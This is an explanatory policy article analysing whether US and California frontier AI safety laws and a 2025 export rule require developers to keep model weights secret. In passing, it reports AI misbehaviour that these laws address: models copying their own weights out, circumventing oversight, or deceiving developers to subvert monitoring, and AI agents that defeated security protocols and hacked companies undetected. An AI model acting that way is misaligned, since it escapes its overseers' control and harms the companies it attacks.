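# Do frontier AI safety bills require developers to keep model weights secret?

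## Model weights and the kinds of rule that can apply to them

Frontier AI safety laws set duties for the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, the European Union's AI Act has similar provisions, and several federal drafts appeared in the United States in 2026. Many of these texts mention a model's weights, for instance in cybersecurity duties or in lists of incidents that a company must report. A developer that releases a model openly gives away its weights, so these mentions raise the question of whether developers must keep weights secret. The answer depends on what weights are and on which act each rule forbids or requires.

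### What weights are and what their holder can do

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on an input, such as a typed question, to produce an output. Engineers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it as code. The program's outputs are meaningless until it is trained. Training runs large quantities of data through the program while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. Those learned numbers are the weights, and a large model has tens of billions of them or more. This account follows the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that controls sensitive exports. The Bureau singled out weights because outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting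 code in public documents, or reverse engineer them, but producing new weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without the developer seeing how they use it, and can also modify it. One way to modify it is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller body of new data and costs far less than training from scratch. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists other methods that need no new data, such as merging several models. Access to the weights lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records to an outside company, but it also lets someone train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests and pass the altered version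 on.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users reach the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. It loses these controls with an open-weight model, whose weights it has published for anyone to download. The contrast is not absolute, because users also use prompts to get around the safeguards on hosted models, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API. There are also intermediate options, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. The term "open-source" is used more loosely than "open-weight". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code.

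A developer cannot undo publication, because every download is a complete copy. It can take the files off a site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, but people who already have them can share them by other routes. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Licence terms also give the developer little control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although Meta's terms prohibited it. Very large models may be somewhat easier to control, since they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests.

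Stealing model weights has much the same effect as publishing them. Such theft is usually called exfiltration, which means copying weights out of the developer's systems without permission, whether an outsider, an insider or the model itself does it. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Publication differs from theft in that the developer consents to it, and much of the law on weights depends on that difference.

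### Five kinds of rule

A legislature concerned about weights has several instruments available, and they demand quite different things of a developer:

- A ban on publishing weights. The developer may not release them at all, or may not do so until a public authority has cleared the model (pre-release approval).
- A duty to secure unreleased weights. The developer must protect weights that it has not published against exfiltration.
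- A duty to report theft. If somebody takes the weights, the developer must tell an authority, usually within a fixed time.
- A duty to show weights to an authority or auditor. An inspector gets access, and the public does not.
- A duty to publish documents about a model. The developer must tell the public how it tests the model and limits its risks, in writing.

Only the ban requires developers to keep weights secret. The duty to secure unreleased weights comes closest, because weights stay secret while they are well guarded. But the developer can still choose to publish them, just as a company that must protect its unannounced financial results from leaks can still announce them. Once the weights are published, the duty no longer applies to them.

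This depends on drafting. If a law required developers to prevent any unauthorised person from obtaining or modifying the weights of any powerful model, with no exception for weights the developer had chosen to publish, an open-weight developer could hardly comply. The duty would in effect ban open-weight release, whatever the law called it. Words such as "unreleased" or "nonpublic" therefore matter a good deal. Wording also matters in reporting duties. If the definition of an incident requires that somebody acted without authorisation, a developer that deliberately publishes its weights does not have to report the release as an incident.

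A duty to show weights to an inspector makes them less secret, since one more party sees them. The law may require the inspector to keep them confidential, but that duty does not stop the developer from publishing them. Inspection also does not always involve handing over the weights, because an evaluator can test much of a model's behaviour through an API.

Redaction provisions can also be mistaken for a requirement to keep weights secret. Laws that require developers to publish safety documents commonly let them first remove trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because competitors lack it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that publishing a safety document, often in redacted form, is one of the measures that recur across them. Redaction is optional and applies only to the text of the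 document, which does not contain the weights. A developer could therefore publish a heavily redacted safety document and the full weights without violating either the duty to publish or the terms for redaction.

### A direct restriction: the US export rule of January 2025

For a rule aimed at the weights themselves, the best American example comes from export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its framework as an interim final rule, effective 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. Besides tightening controls on AI chips, the rule added an entry, numbered 4E091, to the list of items that need an export licence. The entry covered the parameters of any model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", and a note defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Exporters needed a licence for every destination in the world. (The Bureau's introduction speaks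 of "more than" 10^26 operations, but the list entry is the operative text.)

The threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Bureau's worked example is a single layer of a network with N weights. Passing one data point forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations, and passing the correction backward takes another 4N. Each data point therefore takes 6N operations, and a training set of D data points requires 6ND. If the same arithmetic holds for a whole model with a trillion weights, the model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations at 10^26 / (6 × 10^12), or about 17 trillion data points. Fine-tuning also counts towards the total. Under certain conditions, so does the computing behind another model that generated the data for more than a tenth of the training.

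Officials were to refuse licences by default to recipients headquartered anywhere other than the United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in the listed places could receive weights without a licence, even at sites in most other countries, if the storage site met security conditions. The rule therefore attached an unusually detailed duty to secure weights to its restriction on moving them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, gives the conditions in full. Weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. Operators had to cap the rate at which data could leave through each interface. If somebody could still extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, access had to run through a narrow, reviewed API.

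Under Note 1 to the entry, the control did not cover the parameters of any model that the developer had "published". It also did not cover models derived from a published one, unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations. The guidelines for foreign data centres ended with a clause that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The Bureau also placed no new restriction on API access.

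A further note exempted unpublished models that were no more advanced than the best published one, since people have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Each stronger open release could therefore have raised the control's threshold.

Although the rule was written to keep the most advanced weights out of the wrong hands, it required a developer to get a licence to send its weights to one company in India but not to post them for the entire world. The Bureau left publication unrestricted partly because it generally does not regulate published material, and partly because of the models that existed at the time. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it concluded that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks". It said this finding held "for now" and that the government would keep monitoring open-weight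 models.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance fell due, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that officials had been told not to enforce the rule and that a formal repeal would follow. The press release did not itself repeal the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until the department completes a proper rulemaking.

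That step appears to have come in November 2026. The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the Bureau had formally repealed the rule and exempted US-headquartered firms from restrictions in five countries. The exemption matches an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main changes the law firm describes concern chips.

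In the meantime, the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict particular models without a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement extended to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, whereas the 2025 rule had made an exception for regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed countries. The government's action also covered access to the models, which the 2025 rule had not restricted. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

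### The usual parts of a frontier AI law

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the developer's conduct more than the movement of weights, and most of them have the same few parts. A threshold determines who must comply. In the US texts it is usually 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in the export rule. A company that has trained a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and "large" frontier developers, which also meet a revenue or spending test, have heavier duties. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including how it secures weights. Most US texts define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must also issue a transparency report for each new model when they deploy it, which means making it available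 to third parties. They must report critical safety incidents, a defined class of dangerous events, to the authorities. New York's law requires this within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with severity. CSIS found security measures, such as protecting weights against unauthorised access, in every framework it compared except a proposal by Anthropic. It does not list a ban on publishing weights among the common elements.

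## California's vetoed SB 1047

The claim that AI safety bills outlaw open-weight models took hold in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that February. By the summer, well-known researchers and investors were warning that it would end open-source AI, by which most of them meant models with published weights. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September. The warnings were largely accurate about the early drafts, and after the amendments they still had merit for one group of the bill's duties.

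The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version of the bill that legislators passed, applied to "covered models", defined as models trained on more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. No open-weight model had reached the 10^26 threshold at the time, so the dispute was about future releases. The most powerful open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (July 2024).

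### What the final text required

The bill would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before training a covered model, to prevent "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model and all derivatives "controlled by the developer". The protections would have had to be appropriate to the risks, including attacks by highly skilled and well-funded intruders.

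SB 1047 required developers to secure unreleased weights, and the duty was unusually broad because it covered misuse and modification as well as theft. The words "controlled by the developer" limited the duty so that it did not indirectly ban publication. The bill counted even "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so on the natural reading the duty did not extend to a copy on a stranger's computer, which the developer did not control.

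The developer would also have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of "a covered model controlled by a developer" and all derivatives the developer controlled. A separate rule applied to operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed the ability to shut off the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. The operator could therefore have cut off such a customer for running downloaded weights, whoever had developed them.

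The duties of care were not limited to models the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" so that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not make the model or a derivative available to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

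SB 1047 would have required open-weight developers to consider what others might do with their weights after release. A developer's written safety protocol would have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill's definition of a modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model".

Under SB 1047, developers judged for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable and did not need approval before releasing a model. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

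A developer's responsibility for other people's versions of its model would have depended on how much those people had changed it. Anyone whose fine-tuning passed both the compute and cost thresholds would have become the developer of a new covered model. Unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning would have counted as derivatives of the original.

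The passage on lightly fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting error. A June summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) treated any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The final text added a cost condition, and read literally, it covered such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. On that reading, a cheap fine-tune that removed a model's refusals would not have been a derivative. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. Even on the literal reading, a court might have found that the original release "materially enabled" any harm the cheap version caused.

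### Theft, escape and "inadvertent release"

Developers would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The definition listed four categories of event, one of which covered weights: "Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. New York's RAISE Act later reused much of this wording.

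The bill's definition of a reportable incident included the "inadvertent" release of model weights. This covered an employee who uploads the files to a public server by mistake, but not a company that publishes them on purpose. Without the word "inadvertent", any open-weight launch of a covered model could have been reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm. The definition also included theft, unauthorised access and escape, but a planned publication is none of these.

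Whether the developer would have had to report "malicious use" of published weights is less clear. Someone who downloads the weights and uses them to plan an attack is using them maliciously, even if the developer released them deliberately. The reporting duty applied to incidents affecting "the covered model, or any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". If a downloaded copy counts only as a derivative, the developer would not have had to report the attack, because it does not control the copy. But the bill did not attach the control condition to "the covered model", so the attorney general could have argued that misuse of the published weights affected the model itself.

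### Copies beyond the developer's control

Opponents' most substantial argument was that a developer cannot switch off or answer for copies of a model it no longer holds. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, made this argument most clearly in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, written against an early draft. The group pointed out that after a download, "by design developers no longer have control over a model". It asked how anyone could then carry out a shutdown, and proposed limiting the developer's obligations to cases where it had control.

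Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to the shutdown duty on behalf of universities. Li (2024) wrote in a commentary for *Fortune*, "This kill switch will devastate the open-source community." She expected programmers to hesitate before building on software that somebody else could delete, and worried about students who learn from open-weight models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, raised the same concern about entrepreneurs in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Businesses that build on a hosted model already run this risk because its developer can withdraw it at any time. The risk would have been new for downloaded weights if the shutdown duty applied to them.

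The other half of the argument concerned responsibility for misuse. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, compared a model to a word processor or a web browser. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) wrote that a model's creator "can not ensure that a model is never used to do something harmful". In August, the open-source organisations Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) similarly wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. They added that policing the users of general-purpose tools would seriously damage privacy.

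Industry groups objected in more legal terms. A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, complained that developers might be "held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control". Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024).

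### The sponsor's reply and the amendments

Wiener denied from the start that the shutdown duty covered models that had left a developer's possession. In May, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that open-source developers had to be able to shut models down "only while those models remain in their possession". He argued that this made the provision easier on them than on closed developers, whose models never leave their possession. By July, he was answering the charge of a "de facto ban" from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) that a recent amendment had made the limit "crystal clear".

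The definition of full shutdown in the Assembly committee's June summary included "a covered model" without qualification. Only for derivatives did it limit the duty to those in the developer's control. The same summary said the open-source community could "rest easy". On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that the duty still applied to all covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not". Wiener could have answered that downloaded copies were derivatives, so the limit already applied to them. But a developer deciding whether to release a $100 million model would not want to depend on that inference.

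The legislature amended the bill twice more, on 19 and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The final version settled the matter by applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well as derivatives. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made this point against Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*, based on his understanding of the latest version. The legislature also removed a provision in the June version that let a court order the "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". The final text mentioned only injunctions and other relief in general terms.

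Other changes narrowed responsibility for misuse. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, stressed that once another company spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, that company, not the original developer, had to ensure the result was safe. Earlier drafts had also required "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk, a phrase that Mozilla and its co-signatories had criticised as open-ended. The final text required reasonable care instead.

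### The part of the objection that survived

These amendments resolved the complaint about shutdown but not the one about responsibility, because most people who alter an open-weight model spend far less than $10 million. Since these users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, Understanding AI concluded that withholding the weights might be the only way to comply. The article was discussing the July draft's stricter standard, but the problem also arises under a duty of reasonable care that extends to derivatives.

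Wiener wrote in his May letter that a developer whose tests found no extremely hazardous capabilities was "in the clear". A developer that did find them would have had to take reasonable precautions. This duty was the same for open and closed developers, but the company behind a hosted model can still intervene after release, while an open-weight developer must rely largely on safeguards inside the weights. If an open-weight model could help somebody build a biological weapon, it is hard to see what precaution short of withholding the weights would have been enough.

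Wiener did not really dispute this. In the same letter he committed to protecting open release "in the vast majority of cases", which leaves room for exceptions. Some of the bill's supporters saw those exceptions as its purpose. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped". The article argued that this makes sense for threats to human survival but is less convincing for ordinary dangers. Truck manufacturers, for example, don't have to certify that their trucks will never carry a bomb. A model that helps criminals attack computer networks may help defenders even more, and it was unclear whether a developer could have cited those benefits in court.

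Wiener argued more broadly that developers already faced this liability. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause injury or property damage, and anyone harmed by a model of any size can try to sue. SB 1047 would have let only the attorney general sue. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than he suggested, since contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. This point has some weight for business customers, but much less for victims of a cyberattack or a weapon, who would have no contract with the developer.

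The final text therefore did not ban open-weight models or generally require developers to keep weights secret. It did forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which could have effectively banned some future open-weight models. Despite the amendments, Mozilla (2024) was still warning of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem on 30 August, the day after the bill's final passage.

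### The veto

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention open source or model weights.

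Opponents nonetheless celebrated the veto. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source "came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize". Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which became law without SB 1047's shutdown and pre-training requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

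## California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law has been in force since January 2026. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for recommendations. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The resulting bill was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

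SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, creates two duties that mention model weights, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, and frontier developers must report certain incidents in which someone accesses, alters or takes weights. Neither duty stops a developer from publishing weights.

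### Who must comply

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model that meets the common threshold of 10^26 training operations. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a frontier AI framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.

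Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold therefore has to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it fails to. The committee noted that recent amendments had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

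### Securing "unreleased model weights"

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, which has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. One is the cybersecurity that protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The word "unreleased" limits this item to weights that the developer has kept to itself, and it implies that a developer may release others. A developer that posts a model's weights for download no longer has to describe how it protects them. If a model is available only through an API, its weights are still unreleased, even if millions of people use it, so the developer must cover them in its framework. The law does not define "unreleased", which leaves some doubt about weights shared with a few partners under contract. They probably still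 count as unreleased, since the public cannot get them.

"Unauthorized" narrows the item further, because a developer that decides to send weights to a customer has authorised the transfer. "Internal or external parties" covers the developer's own staff as well as outside hackers. It is less clear whether a model that copies its own weights counts as a "party". Another item partly covers that case by requiring developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight.

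SB 53 sets no minimum security standard. Developers choose their own protections, describe them and must then follow the description. A separate item refers to national, international and industry standards, but developers only have to explain how they approach incorporating them. The version summarised in the same committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was slightly more demanding. It already referred to "unreleased model weights", but it required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", a phrase that the enacted text does not contain.

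ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, considers SB 53 far too weak. It objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks and still comply. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing an updated policy. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could apparently loosen its protection of weights before explaining why. ARI added that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

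The "essentially nothing" company is an extreme case, and leading developers had made more serious promises before the law existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared policies that developers had published voluntarily, and every policy it studied committed the developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous. SB 53 made such promises enforceable, because the attorney general can now seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This gives the item on weights some force, but it may also lead careful companies to promise less.

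### Publishing weights counts as deployment

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly meets this definition. "Modification" and "copying" describe an open-weight release better than they describe API access, because API users never receive a copy of the model. The definition excludes making a model available mainly so that a third party can develop or evaluate it, so a developer can give weights to an outside tester without deploying the model.

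Deployment triggers a duty to publish a transparency report, which has to appear before the release or at the same time. Every frontier developer must provide seven pieces of information:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use, which for an open-weight model would include licence terms

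Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A model card, the description developers commonly publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information.

No state office reviews the report or approves the model, and there is no waiting period, so a developer could publish the weights and the report at the same time. A bad result does not block the release either. ARI pointed out that SB 53 does not require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system to reduce it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a developer that released a model it knew to be dangerous could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

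A large developer could restrict itself through its own framework. If a company wrote in its framework that it would never publish the weights of a model above some level of capability, and then published them anyway, it would be breaking the law. But the company could revise that restriction.

### The condition that somebody is hurt

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The one about weights is "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury". A theft of weights that hurts nobody therefore does not have to be reported under this definition. Under SB 1047, the theft would only have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

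Two of the other kinds of incident also require actual harm. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the other is death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require harm, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

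The injury condition was a late addition. The July analysis shows that the version the committee heard on 16 July 2025 lacked it and would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights to the attorney general within 15 days. Legislators amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The changes were substantial enough to send the bill back to the committee, as its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

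The committee's September analysis presented these amendments as a response to the bill's opponents. One amendment limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". An analysis for the full Assembly, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), likewise described a system for reporting incidents "that have materialized". Legislators also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category and directed reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

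The July wording fits the stated purpose of incident reporting better. Even in September, the committee wrote that reports were meant to help identify and mitigate potential harms before they grew into catastrophes. If weights are stolen, a report is most useful soon after the theft, when the authorities might still find the thief or warn likely targets. But the July wording was very broad. Read literally, it covered an employee who opened a file of weights without permission, and receiving many such reports would not have helped anyone. A requirement that the event raise the risk of serious harm, as in SB 1047, would have excluded these cases without delaying reports until someone was injured.

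The condition also assumes that a developer will know whether a stolen copy contributed to an injury, but the developer may never find out. Financial losses do not meet the condition. If criminals used stolen weights to take $900 million from banks without hurting anybody, the theft of the weights would not qualify, and the loss would also fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk.

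Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A theft counts as such an incident only once it results in injury, so the 15 days could begin long after the developer noticed the theft. If such an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On a literal reading, this rule does not cover a theft that threatens lives but has not yet injured anyone. Members of the public can also send reports to the office. The signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025) described the system as one for "potential critical safety incidents", which sounds broader than the mandatory reporting rules.

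The law's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly. Their definition covers the weights of any foundation model, including those below the compute threshold, and counts "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death and injury. It helps determine which employees the provisions protect, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not extend the duty to report. Protected employees can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law. An engineer in this group who found that their employer, a large developer, guarded its weights less carefully than it had promised in its framework would have grounds to do so.

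### What developers must disclose, and what they may redact

SB 53 does not require developers to give model weights to the public or the state. The public receives frameworks and transparency reports. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, which need only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The law gives officials no power to inspect a model. The July committee amendments would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but legislators dropped the audit requirement in September.

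Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The cybersecurity ground is most relevant to the part of a framework on model weights, because precise details of a company's defences would help an attacker. The published version may therefore contain little more than a general assurance on this point. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law.

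Industry groups still thought companies would have to disclose too much. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from the state. Their joint letter, which the committee reproduced, also asked that confidential information be exempted outright, so that companies would not have to justify each redaction. These objections were about documents describing models, since the bill never required companies to disclose the weights.

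### Open-source developers

Supporters' arguments relevant to open-source developers were mainly about the bill's thresholds and its reliance on disclosure. In a letter reproduced in the same analysis, the AI company Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic also welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies, which it thought less likely to build powerful models. Most people who adapt open-weight models use far fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so they have no duties under the law.

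A small fine-tuning run probably does not make somebody a frontier developer, even if they adapt a frontier model, because the definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The text could be clearer, because another clause counts the original training run towards the total for a modified model.

The three trade groups argued that the bill neglected this part of the industry and asked for provisions that reflected open-source models. They pointed out that other companies routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk, and asked legislators to state that the original developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". The enacted text contains no such exclusion.

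The omission matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not require developers to prevent harm from other people's versions of their models. However, a developer must report incidents involving "one or more of its frontier models", and the law leaves unclear whether that includes a copy fine-tuned by someone else.

The trade groups also made, in effect, the opposite complaint, that SB 53 exempted too many developers. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, to show that small firms can build influential and potentially risky systems. The governor's expert group had raised the same concern about thresholds based on a company's characteristics. Their letter somewhat overstated the gap, since smaller frontier developers do have reporting duties. But a company below the revenue threshold can publish a frontier model's weights without a framework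 or any summary of catastrophic risks.

### The first year and the proposals of November 2026

The law's first year has produced little public evidence about how well developers protect their weights. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce an anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Even a complete summary could omit thefts of weights, because developers only have to report thefts that lead to injury.

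*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, also lists basic questions about implementation that remain open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. Requiring more detail could make the item on weights considerably more informative. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their summary gives examples of models that exploited unknown software flaws or got into outside databases without authorisation, but none of stolen weights.

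Similar events led Newsom to reopen the law. His order of 18 September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It asked state agencies to study four changes:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs
- having such organisations verify the safety documents that developers must file
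- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of critical safety incidents

The order does not mention weights, but several of these changes would affect them. Independent verification of frameworks would cover the item on unreleased weights, so an outsider would check whether the company's protections existed and worked. California had passed a law earlier that month on certifying verification organisations, and the order required officials to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. A broader definition of loss of control might cover a model that copied its own weights out of the company, even if nobody was hurt. It would not clearly cover theft by human hackers, which would still have to meet the injury condition unless legislators changed that too.

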